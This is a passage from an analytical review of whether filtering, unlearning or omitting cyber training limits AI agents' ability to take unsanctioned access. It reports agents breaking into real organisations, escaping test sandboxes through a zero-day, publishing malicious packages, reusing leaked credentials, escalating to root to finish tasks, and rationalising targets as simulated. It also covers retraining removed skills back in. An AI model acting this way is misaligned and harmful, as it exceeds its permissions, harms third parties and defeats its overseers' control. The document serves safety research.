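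Roland and colleagues did include cybersecurity, using a related method that stores each sensitive subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, research papers and ordinary code, with extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the modules off, the model performed about as poorly on the sensitive subjects as one trained on filtered data, and almost as well on the general material as one trained on everything. This suggests that a model can lose what it learned from specialist cybersecurity literature and still do ordinary programming.

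However, the cybersecurity material consisted of about 40 million tokens of research papers, and the test measured only how well the model predicted more such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still know how to use a password from a configuration file, since it would have learned this from ordinary code. The score for general material combined code with web pages and papers, so it could hide some loss in coding ability. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

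Unlearning has had mixed effects on related knowledge. Li and colleagues' altered model kept its score on college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of computer security, including introductory material. They cautioned that erasing this knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a more selective result. Its method trained a model to do badly on offensive cyber questions and well on general computing questions, and the model's performance fell sharply on the offensive questions with little effect on the general ones. Li and colleagues had used general encyclopedia articles to represent the knowledge the model should keep, so choosing that text more carefully may prevent some of the damage they saw.

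Knowledge of code seems harder to remove. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on programming tasks, where a developer might want to remove copyrighted code, and found that these methods left models practically unusable for writing code. Its own method did better by lowering the probability of the unwanted code while preserving the model's other predictions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of damage occurs because harmful and harmless technical tasks share vocabulary, syntax and ways of reasoning, so a change meant for one spreads to the other through shared weights.

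None of these experiments had an agent repair a server or look for a key. A model that cannot answer a multiple-choice question about an attack tool may still complete the billing repair, which doesn't require one. Researchers would have to run a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same repairs to find out how much removal impairs operations work, and then test whether the filtered model could still take access without authorisation. They would also need to look beyond pretraining, because a developer can leave cyber tasks out of a commercial model's later training.

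### Recovery by retraining

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including on the subject that its developer removed. Unlearning gives little protection against this. Shilov and colleagues found that training on 13 million tokens about the missing subject restored a model's normal performance after RMU, compared with 92 million after selective gradient masking or strict filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the placeholder method. The hopeful result that Li and colleagues reported in 2024 came from testing trick prompts, a weaker attack than retraining, on only one question from each subject. An automated search for these prompts still failed after 2,500 attempts to improve them, although it had broken the original model in fewer than 50.

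Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish between stopping a model from expressing knowledge and true forgetting, which would leave the model equivalent to one that had never seen the text. They reviewed three families of unlearning methods and concluded that none achieves true forgetting. They consider true forgetting the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker who holds the weights can recover whatever the model has not truly forgotten.

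Filtering lasts longer, but it is still cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest protein model, which has 3 billion parameters, for about 80 dollars of computing time. They estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text. Token counts from different experiments are hard to compare. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted retraining for about 300 million. The results differ partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well it answered test questions.

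O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training text, because the computing is cheap. They note that Li and colleagues spent over 200,000 dollars on their benchmark and its datasets, which cover only relatively harmless knowledge. This obstacle would hardly exist for access skills. Public manuals explain how to use sudo, replace passwords and start cloud machines, and a company's own repair records contain worked examples. A company that trained a filtered model on those records to improve its maintenance work might restore access skills unintentionally. A developer can prevent outsiders from retraining the model by keeping the weights private, but customers may still be able to retrain it if the developer offers that as a service.

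### Recovery by reading

A model can also regain missing knowledge by reading it, without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, which another model had written from the summaries of scientific papers. An expert could answer them from memory, but a non-expert would need the summary. Each model saw only the question in the closed-book version, and the summary as well in the open-book version. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and reason, so they did well on the open-book version.

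A safeguard called circuit breaking did prevent this. It is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the model processes text on a dangerous subject. Models with circuit breaking failed to answer many of the questions even when given the summary. But when O'Brien and colleagues first retrained the models on the subject and then supplied the summaries, every safeguard and combination of safeguards they tried failed.

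An agent normally works under open-book conditions. Linux comes with a manual for each command, and cloud companies publish instructions for starting a machine. An agent with web search can find the rest, and often it does not need to search. If it types a database command incorrectly, the error message may include the correct form. Filtering would therefore slow an agent down more than it would stop it, especially when the agent lacks only one command or the location of one file.

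The open-book test was easier than most real work, since each answer was in a short passage and the model only had to recognise it. To exploit an unfamiliar flaw, an agent might have to combine several documents and carry out a plan over many steps, and a model without background knowledge might fail. The test also used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and no training in tool use. Current agents are much better at following technical instructions, so they would probably recover more by reading than that model did.

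O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can supply dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model gives that person little extra help. This is somewhat reassuring about human attackers, but not about an agent that takes access on its own initiative, because the agent does the searching and no person has to learn anything.

A company could cut off the agent's web access and remove the manuals, but the agent would then have less information for fixing unfamiliar problems. Circuit breaking would also interfere with legitimate work, because an agent whose internal activity became scrambled whenever it read about credentials could not follow the company's procedure for replacing a password.

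## What happened when a developer left cyber tasks out of training?

Most experiments on filtering and unlearning used small models. In 2026, however, Anthropic tried to limit the cyber skills of large commercial models and published test results for each one. Cyber skills include privilege escalation and credential handling, but none of the tests covered compute provisioning.

Anthropic sells its Opus models to anyone but restricts its more powerful Mythos models to vetted users, largely because they are so good at exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Its successor, Mythos 5, is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards.

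### Opus 4.7: weakening cyber skills during training

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, a week after announcing that it would limit access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means weakening the model's cyber skills while preserving its other skills. ITPro, a technology news site, concluded that the company had deliberately toned the cyber skills down. Anthropic's phrase could mean anything from leaving certain exercises out of training to unlearning.

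Any effect was hard to see in the test results. Anthropic rated Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities as "roughly similar" to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Both models scored 96% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Opus 4.7 wrote full exploits for the Firefox browser in 1.2% of trials, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6. It made partial progress in 45.2% of trials, compared with 22.8%, although Anthropic later gave a lower figure of 35.2% for partial progress or better.

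Opus 4.7 was generally more capable than Opus 4.6, so similar cyber scores could mean that the reduction cancelled out some of the improvement. But Cybench left almost no room for improvement, and the model did improve on the Firefox test. To measure the reduction's effect, Anthropic would have had to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the reduction. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also do not suggest a dramatic loss. According to gentic.news, Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, not far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 52.4%. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

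### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5: no training on cyber tasks

Anthropic then took a simpler approach and intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. A training task is an exercise that a model attempts and is graded on, usually after pretraining. An ordinary coding task might require the model to correct a program until it passes a set of checks, while a cyber task might require it to produce a working exploit.

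Leaving out such exercises is a much milder measure than filtering the pretraining data. The model can still read about exploits, stolen passwords and misconfigured servers, and misses only the practice. Anthropic says it cleaned the training data for Opus 5 by removing duplicates and classifying material, but does not mention a filter for security topics, so Opus 5 has probably read a great deal about attacks.

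Opus 4.8, released in May, was no weaker than Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that it wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7, and reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 73.1%. The two models were about equal on another test, in which models look for flaws in open-source software and try to exploit them, though Opus 4.7 got further on a few targets.

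Opus 5 followed in July and improved far more. Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on several tests, with the safety classifiers switched off.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is named after a Google project that looks for flaws by feeding unusual inputs to open-source programs. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 software projects. The model has to find a flaw without any hint about where it is, then develop it into an attack. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash involving an error in how the program uses memory. Higher scores require more control over the program's memory, and a score of 1.0 means the model controls which instructions the program runs next.

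The Firefox 147 test starts at a later stage. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser, which fall into 50 categories. It must work out which ones an attacker could use and write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. Each model had five attempts per category, or 250 in total. The test leaves out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised part of the browser, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

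ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix for the flaw, which helps it locate the flaw. It can earn up to 16 points, called flags, for gaining the successive abilities an attacker needs. A complete exploit lets the attacker run any code. In one version of the test, the software prompts the model to keep trying if it stops early.

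CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyber operation. The model must plan and complete a series of steps that depend on one another, recover from its errors, and deal with monitoring software and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's scenarios.

| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
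| OSS-Fuzz | Targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags out of 16, with prompts to continue | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
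| CyScenarioBench | Average share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turned fewer of them into exploits. Of the Firefox trials in which each model had at least partial success, Mythos 5 completed the exploit in 98%, Opus 5 in 60% and Opus 4.8 in 13%.

Lack of practice could explain why Opus 5 lagged at exploiting memory errors but not at finding them. Finding a memory error is much like ordinary debugging, which a coding model practises constantly. Exploiting one means turning a crash into control of the program, which often involves getting around defences such as a memory layout that changes each time the program starts. Few programmers ever have to do this, so a model that never practises it in training has few other chances to learn it. If this explanation is right, leaving out cyber tasks kept part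 of a dangerous skill out of Opus 5 while preserving the part that defenders use most.

However, leaving cyber tasks out of training did not stop the skill from growing quickly, though it may have held back some of the growth. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was trained on these tasks, yet Opus 5 was far better at writing exploits. The share of Firefox trials that ended in a full exploit rose about sixfold within two months, and the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability.

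Opus 5 also caught up with Mythos Preview on one of these tests, ExploitBench. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its cyber skills, and in May it reported that the model averaged 9.90 flags. Opus 5, which anyone could buy in July, averaged 10.14. Anthropic changed some of the test's settings in between, but Opus 4.8 scored 5.45 in the earlier run and 5.56 in the later one, so the changes probably made little difference. Opus 5 remained behind on the other two exploit tests, where Mythos Preview wrote full exploits in 70.8% of Firefox trials and completed 12 on OSS-Fuzz. Leaving out cyber tasks may therefore have delayed some exploit skills by only a few months and others by longer.

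On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, Opus 5 came close to matching Mythos 5 when each attempt had a two-hour limit. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so the comparison is less reliable than one with an independent judge.

Easy tests can miss a large difference in exploit skills. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 scored only about four percentage points below Mythos Preview, yet Mythos Preview wrote full Firefox exploits eight times as often. Anthropic wrote that when Mythos Preview came out, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure it. Epoch AI, a research group, found the same problem in comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare them. A developer who wants to know whether it has reduced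 a model's exploit skills therefore needs tests hard enough for its strongest model.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. In each test, the attacker starts inside a network and must move through several machines to reach a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

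Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network called "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, a result the institute judged comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. No model had completed the attack on "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview. Only Mythos Preview had finished that attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

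The institute concluded that Opus 5, once it had gained access, could attack small company networks with weak security about as well as the two Mythos models could. The gap in exploit writing largely disappeared in these tests. The institute plants weaknesses such as reused credentials in its networks, so an attacker can often advance by noticing one. These weaknesses probably require less exploit-writing skill than the flaws in a modern browser do.

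These results are more relevant to access skills than the browser tests are, because an agent that takes unsanctioned access on a company's servers is more likely to find a reused password than to need a new Chrome exploit. Leaving cyber tasks out of training seems to have weakened the more specialised kind of privilege escalation but had little effect on the ability to combine credentials and careless settings.

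Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations, possibly because its scenarios include defences that respond, while the institute's networks only record suspicious activity. The institute adds that its networks are small, that no human defenders take part, and that the agent receives a starting point and an objective. On the other hand, a higher token limit would probably have improved the results. Chance may also account for some of the disagreement between the two tests, since Anthropic's version of CyScenarioBench has only nine scenarios and there were only ten attempts on "The Last Ones".

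### Why this was not a controlled experiment

Anthropic compared three different models rather than two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in whether their training included cyber tasks, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at almost everything, so the gap between them does not show how much cyber training would have improved Opus 5. That training might have raised it to the level of Mythos 5, or it might have made little difference.

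The comparison with Mythos 5 looks fairer at first, since the two models are close on many general tests. For example, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model but did worse at writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. If their general ability is about equal, something else must explain the difference in exploit writing, and the lack of practice on cyber tasks is an obvious candidate.

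Model size may also explain Opus 5's weaker performance on exploits. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that it may be smaller, and size might help more with exploits than with ordinary coding. Outsiders cannot check this. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. thezvi attributes the weaker performance on dangerous tasks only partly to leaving cyber tasks out of training.

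It is also unclear how much cyber training the Mythos models had. harshitrathod (2026) quotes Anthropic's security testers, who called Mythos Preview's skills "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that Anthropic did not explicitly train them. If Mythos 5 had no special training either, leaving out cyber tasks cannot explain why Opus 5 was behind. But Anthropic may have included some security exercises in its general coding training without aiming to teach cyber skills, and may have removed those exercises for the Opus models. Nobody outside the company can tell without a list of the omitted tasks.

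Results from other models also suggest that general ability matters a great deal. Anthropic says that any cyber skill in Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June, probably comes from its general capabilities rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench and solved only 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. Its cyber skill differs greatly from that of Opus 5, although Anthropic did not aim to teach either model such skills. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the UK institute's tests, and that the institute considers attack skills increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

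Leaving out cyber tasks did not obviously hurt Opus 5's performance in ordinary work. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on FrontierBench and outscored every other model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen. It might have scored higher with the missing exercises, and these tests do not separately measure the routine use of passwords and permissions. But a model probably does not need practice in writing exploits to become good at general software work, though penetration testers would have more reason to prefer Mythos 5.

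### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic considered the omission insufficient protection because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests. It therefore gave Opus 5 safety classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, but Opus 5's classifiers let anyone look for flaws in source code. Classifiers had already proved much more effective than the omission at limiting what ordinary users could do. With them switched on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and it made no progress on any Firefox target.

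The Mythos models have since moved further ahead of Opus 5. Anthropic reported on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Anthropic (2026) describes Opus 5.5, released the same month, as matching or exceeding Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, but these cover far more than cyber skills.

It is unclear whether Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training. If it did, it evidently no longer expected this to keep an Opus model's cyber skills low enough for lighter safeguards. Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with cybersecurity safeguards similar in class to those on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic explained that more powerful models need stricter safeguards.

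## Can an agent take access with ordinary skills alone?

Weakening a model's exploit skills prevents unsanctioned access only where the access depends on those skills. An agent needs no exploit to use an administrator key it finds in a configuration file, or to open a web page that should require a login but doesn't. Any competent computer user can do both. Textbook attacks, such as typing database commands into a web form that fails to screen them, take some security knowledge, but beginners' courses teach them. Very few people can find an unknown flaw in well-tested software and write an exploit for it. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations, and the two companies' accounts are fairly detailed about which of these skills the models used.

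### Four intrusions by Anthropic's models

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs ended in break-ins at three real organisations. The search missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. These counts do not give an attack rate because Anthropic does not say in how many of the 141,006 runs a model actually reached the internet.

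All four intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The security company Irregular had built the exercises around fictional targets. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without safety classifiers, and each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

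| Model | How it got in | What it did there | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Used a password it found in a file | Collected more credentials, changed settings, read one person's details | Kept treating the system as part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Exploited basic weaknesses in a company's web application | Downloaded user data, deleted an account | Recognised a real company and continued |
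| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used credentials leaked by a machine that installed it | Opened a security company's live database | Decided that the internet was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Read credentials on an exposed page and used a textbook database attack | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

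In the three cases from July, the models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) that required no login. Anthropic found no use of a complex vulnerability in any of the cases.

Opus 4.7 did the most damage, although Anthropic had tried to weaken its cyber skills during training. It spent about 1,800 actions trying and failing to get the flag from the exercise's target. Then it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. Within 50 actions it had downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, counting 433 of them. It went on to read users' chat histories, and it deleted an account. Three other runs of the same exercise also attacked this company.

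Opus 4.7 wrote exploits poorly compared with the Mythos models. It could not solve an exercise built to challenge hackers, yet it broke into a real business's systems. Many real systems are probably easier to enter than a good test, and a modest cut in exploit skills does nothing to protect them. The case is weaker evidence about removing those skills thoroughly, because Anthropic's attempt to weaken the model had little visible effect on its test scores.

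The early version of Opus 4.6 needed even less skill. It accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that it could no longer complete the exercise and tried to end it, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it explored the network, reached a machine belonging to an outside organisation, and found a file with a password that gave it administrator access. Apart from exploring the network, it followed the same steps as in the billing repair.

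The research model also lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, tried to enter several systems and got into one. Basic techniques fail against a well-maintained system, but an agent that can check thousands of systems in a day has a good chance of finding a neglected one.

### How the models responded to signs of a real target

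The models' skills don't explain why one stopped and the others carried on. Anthropic considers the research model about as capable as Mythos 5, but the two behaved differently.

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real. When Anthropic paused a recorded run at various points and questioned the model, it said the company was real in 89% of its answers and claimed to have authorisation in 75%. When asked who had given the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had. Anthropic also edited the record and let the model continue from there. Adding proof that the company had existed for years made no difference. Adding a notice that prohibited access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

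Mythos 5 was less responsive. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan, the model mentioned that possibility much more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the plan only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated version to attack instead.

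The research model stopped on its own, but it might easily have continued. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But when the instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after these experiments, and now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing and their conduct as reckless.

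### Looking for money, accounts and machines

Mythos 5 spent most of its run on obstacles that had little to do with hacking. In the exercise, it had read setup instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number.

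Mythos 5 looked for a free phone number and found none, so it tried to get the money for one. It tried credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency it could spend, but every attempt failed. Hundreds of actions later, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, which let it create the account. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after publication, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. They probably all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One of these scanners leaked its credentials, and the model used them to open the company's database.

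Renting a machine from a cloud company raises the same difficulties, since a new customer usually has to provide contact details and a means of payment. Mythos 5 is one of Anthropic's best models at writing exploits, but that skill did not get it a phone number. It had the knowledge to sign up for services and pay for them, and lacked only the money. A developer could not remove this knowledge without making the model useless for ordinary office work.

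An agent that finds a suitable credential may not need money. During an OpenAI research run in May 2026, agents found six Hugging Face tokens that their owners had exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI, one agent used a token to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. The token gave the agent the permissions it needed, and this unsanctioned compute provisioning took only the skills of an ordinary customer.

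### Where OpenAI's agents needed an unknown flaw

Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection somebody had left open, but OpenAI's agents had no such connection when they began trying to reach Hugging Face in July. They were working with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. Many of the exercises were too hard for any of OpenAI's models, and the agents looked for the solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

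The test environment allowed the agents to install software only through Artifactory, a program that keeps local copies of software packages. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had discovered a zero-day in Artifactory, a flaw its maker did not yet know about. Exploiting it gave them a route to the internet. Fortune reported that the maker, JFrog, has since fixed the flaw.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. One of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. With access to users' accounts, the agents uploaded files that exploited further flaws in the way Hugging Face's servers processed data. They ran their own commands on 41 worker programs, and they gained administrator-level access on several clusters less than 13 hours after running commands on the first worker. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

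Rare skill mattered in getting out of the test environment and in turning an ordinary user's access into control of Hugging Face's servers. An agent with the exploit skills of Opus 4.7 might have failed at both steps. Much of the rest was ordinary credential handling and cloud administration. The agents tried keys they had found, read further keys from the machines they controlled, and started their own programs on Hugging Face's clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the novelty was the operator's speed and autonomy, and that credentials are what turn initial access into a breach.

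Some of the agents involved did not need rare exploit skills. The agents improvised a message board inside Artifactory, where they posted credentials and working methods. One GPT-5.6 agent used a Hugging Face credential from the board to read protected data. If agents can share what they find, removing exploit skills from most of them achieves little while one still has those skills.

Published exploits can also reduce the skill required. On 19 July, in a separate episode on OpenAI's own network, agents noticed that a machine ran a version of Linux with a publicly known flaw. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it and gained root access, which a security update would have prevented. Adapting an exploit takes more skill than using a password, but much less than finding a new flaw.

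### Taking access without being told to attack

Anthropic's models and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to break into something, so their cases show which skills are enough for an intrusion but not how often an agent would attempt one unasked. The tasks in a few smaller episodes were closer to ordinary work.

In one case, an unfinished version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, then found another way in that somebody had left open. Anthropic classed this as an attempt to access a service by illegitimate means. Anthropic does not say what the evaluation was testing, so the model may have had reason to think breaking in was acceptable.

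OpenAI describes a clearer case from training. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it display a particular time, but the site had no setting for the time. While exploring its machine, the agent found that its web browser was running with root privileges. It used the browser to give itself root access and then changed the time. This privilege escalation relied on a careless setting and required no software flaw. The agent was rewarded for completing the task, which would have made similar behaviour more likely later. In another training run, an agent that needed a protein database file used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token to look for it.

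Anthropic found similar behaviour in some of its training tasks, which used imitation websites and applications. When a fault in the task blocked the intended solution, models occasionally guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords or bypassed logins. They justified this on the grounds that the site was only a simulation, which was true. As in OpenAI's episodes, the agent could not finish its work in the normal way and found an easy way around the obstacle.

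Anthropic also built simulations to compare models. In one, the agent is given an attack exercise that it cannot solve within the stated limits. Actions such as breaking into an outsider's system or planting a malicious package count as severely harmful. In another, the agent does software, data or operations work that it cannot complete without getting past the boundary of its test environment.

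| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the attack exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Cyber skill does not predict these results well. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the comparison but never tried to cross the boundary, while the older Sonnet 4.6 tried most often. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the percentages are probably much higher than in everyday use. The models were also right whenever they concluded that the situation was simulated.

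A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face but simplified the exploits so that any of the models could carry them out. None of the eight released or restricted models that Anthropic tested did so. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, while the regular Opus 4.8 never did. The two versions presumably had similar skills, so they almost certainly differed in their propensity to attack.

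### Which access skills could removal reach?

Of the three access skills, removal could most plausibly reduce privilege escalation, and only where escalation depends on exploiting flaws. OpenAI's agents would have had much more trouble leaving their test environment if they could not find flaws and write exploits. Removing knowledge of textbook attacks as well might have stopped Anthropic's research model. It would not have stopped the agent whose browser already had root privileges, or the early Opus 4.6, which used a password from a file to become an administrator.

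Most of the credentials in these cases were in files, public datasets or the memory of machines the agents already controlled, and an agent that can do ordinary repair work can use them. Guessing common passwords is no harder, because anyone who has read about choosing a good password has seen examples of bad ones. OpenAI's agents also forged the tokens that prove a user's identity, which is one of a few specialised parts of credential handling that a developer might remove.

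Withholding access skills would barely reduce an agent's ability to provision compute, since agents used the normal features of a hosting service or cluster once they had a working credential. Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number because it had no money, so payment and identity checks are likely to limit provisioning more than gaps in a model's knowledge would.

These agents also needed persistence. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions to find its victim, and a model that gave up after fifty would have done no harm. But persistence is not an access skill, and companies want it in an agent that has to repair a server overnight.

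Removing exploit skills would be most useful where an operator has already closed the easier routes. In a system with stray passwords and open endpoints, an agent can get in without an exploit. If the operator has removed these, the agent has to defeat the software that enforces its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory. A model that cannot find or exploit flaws is much less likely to succeed at this.

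## How far can learned restraint be trusted?

An agent that repairs servers will probably keep most of its access skills, so its operator has to rely partly on learned restraint. Researchers measure restraint by giving a model many chances to take too much access and counting how often it does.

### Choosing between narrow and broad tools

An agent can use more power than a job needs even when it has permission for everything it does. Suppose a user asks what time a meeting starts. One tool reads only the calendar, while another opens the whole workspace, including email and files. Both would give the answer, but a mistake with the second could do much more damage. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often eleven models chose the more powerful tool in such cases.

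The test has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task, so the agent never needed a higher-privilege tool. When the agent called a lower-privilege tool, the simulation could return a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent could then retry, switch tools or stop, and it had five turns in total.

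Yang and colleagues define the error formally. Let p(t) be the privilege level of a tool t. Let U_i(x) be the set of tools that can complete task x and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. Choosing the tool t_h at step i is over-privileged if

there is a tool t_ℓ in U_i(x) with p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h).

A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it makes this error. An agent that tries all three lower-privilege tools before turning to a stronger one does not count as over-privileged. The table gives scores for seven of the models. The third column covers scenarios in which the stronger tools offered elevated rights such as root, and the last covers work on servers, cloud services and similar systems.

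| Model | All scenarios | Elevated rights on offer | Infrastructure tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 64.3% |

Six of the eleven models made the error in more than 30% of scenarios. The two worst are small, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B made it in a third of scenarios, so size does not fully explain the errors. All eleven did worse than their own average when elevated rights were available, the case closest to privilege escalation.

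Failures made the models less careful. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. Most oversteps by the small models in Kaya and colleagues' experiment also followed a failed request. People often call on operations agents when something has already failed, so a test in which every tool works would make an agent look more restrained than it is during an outage.

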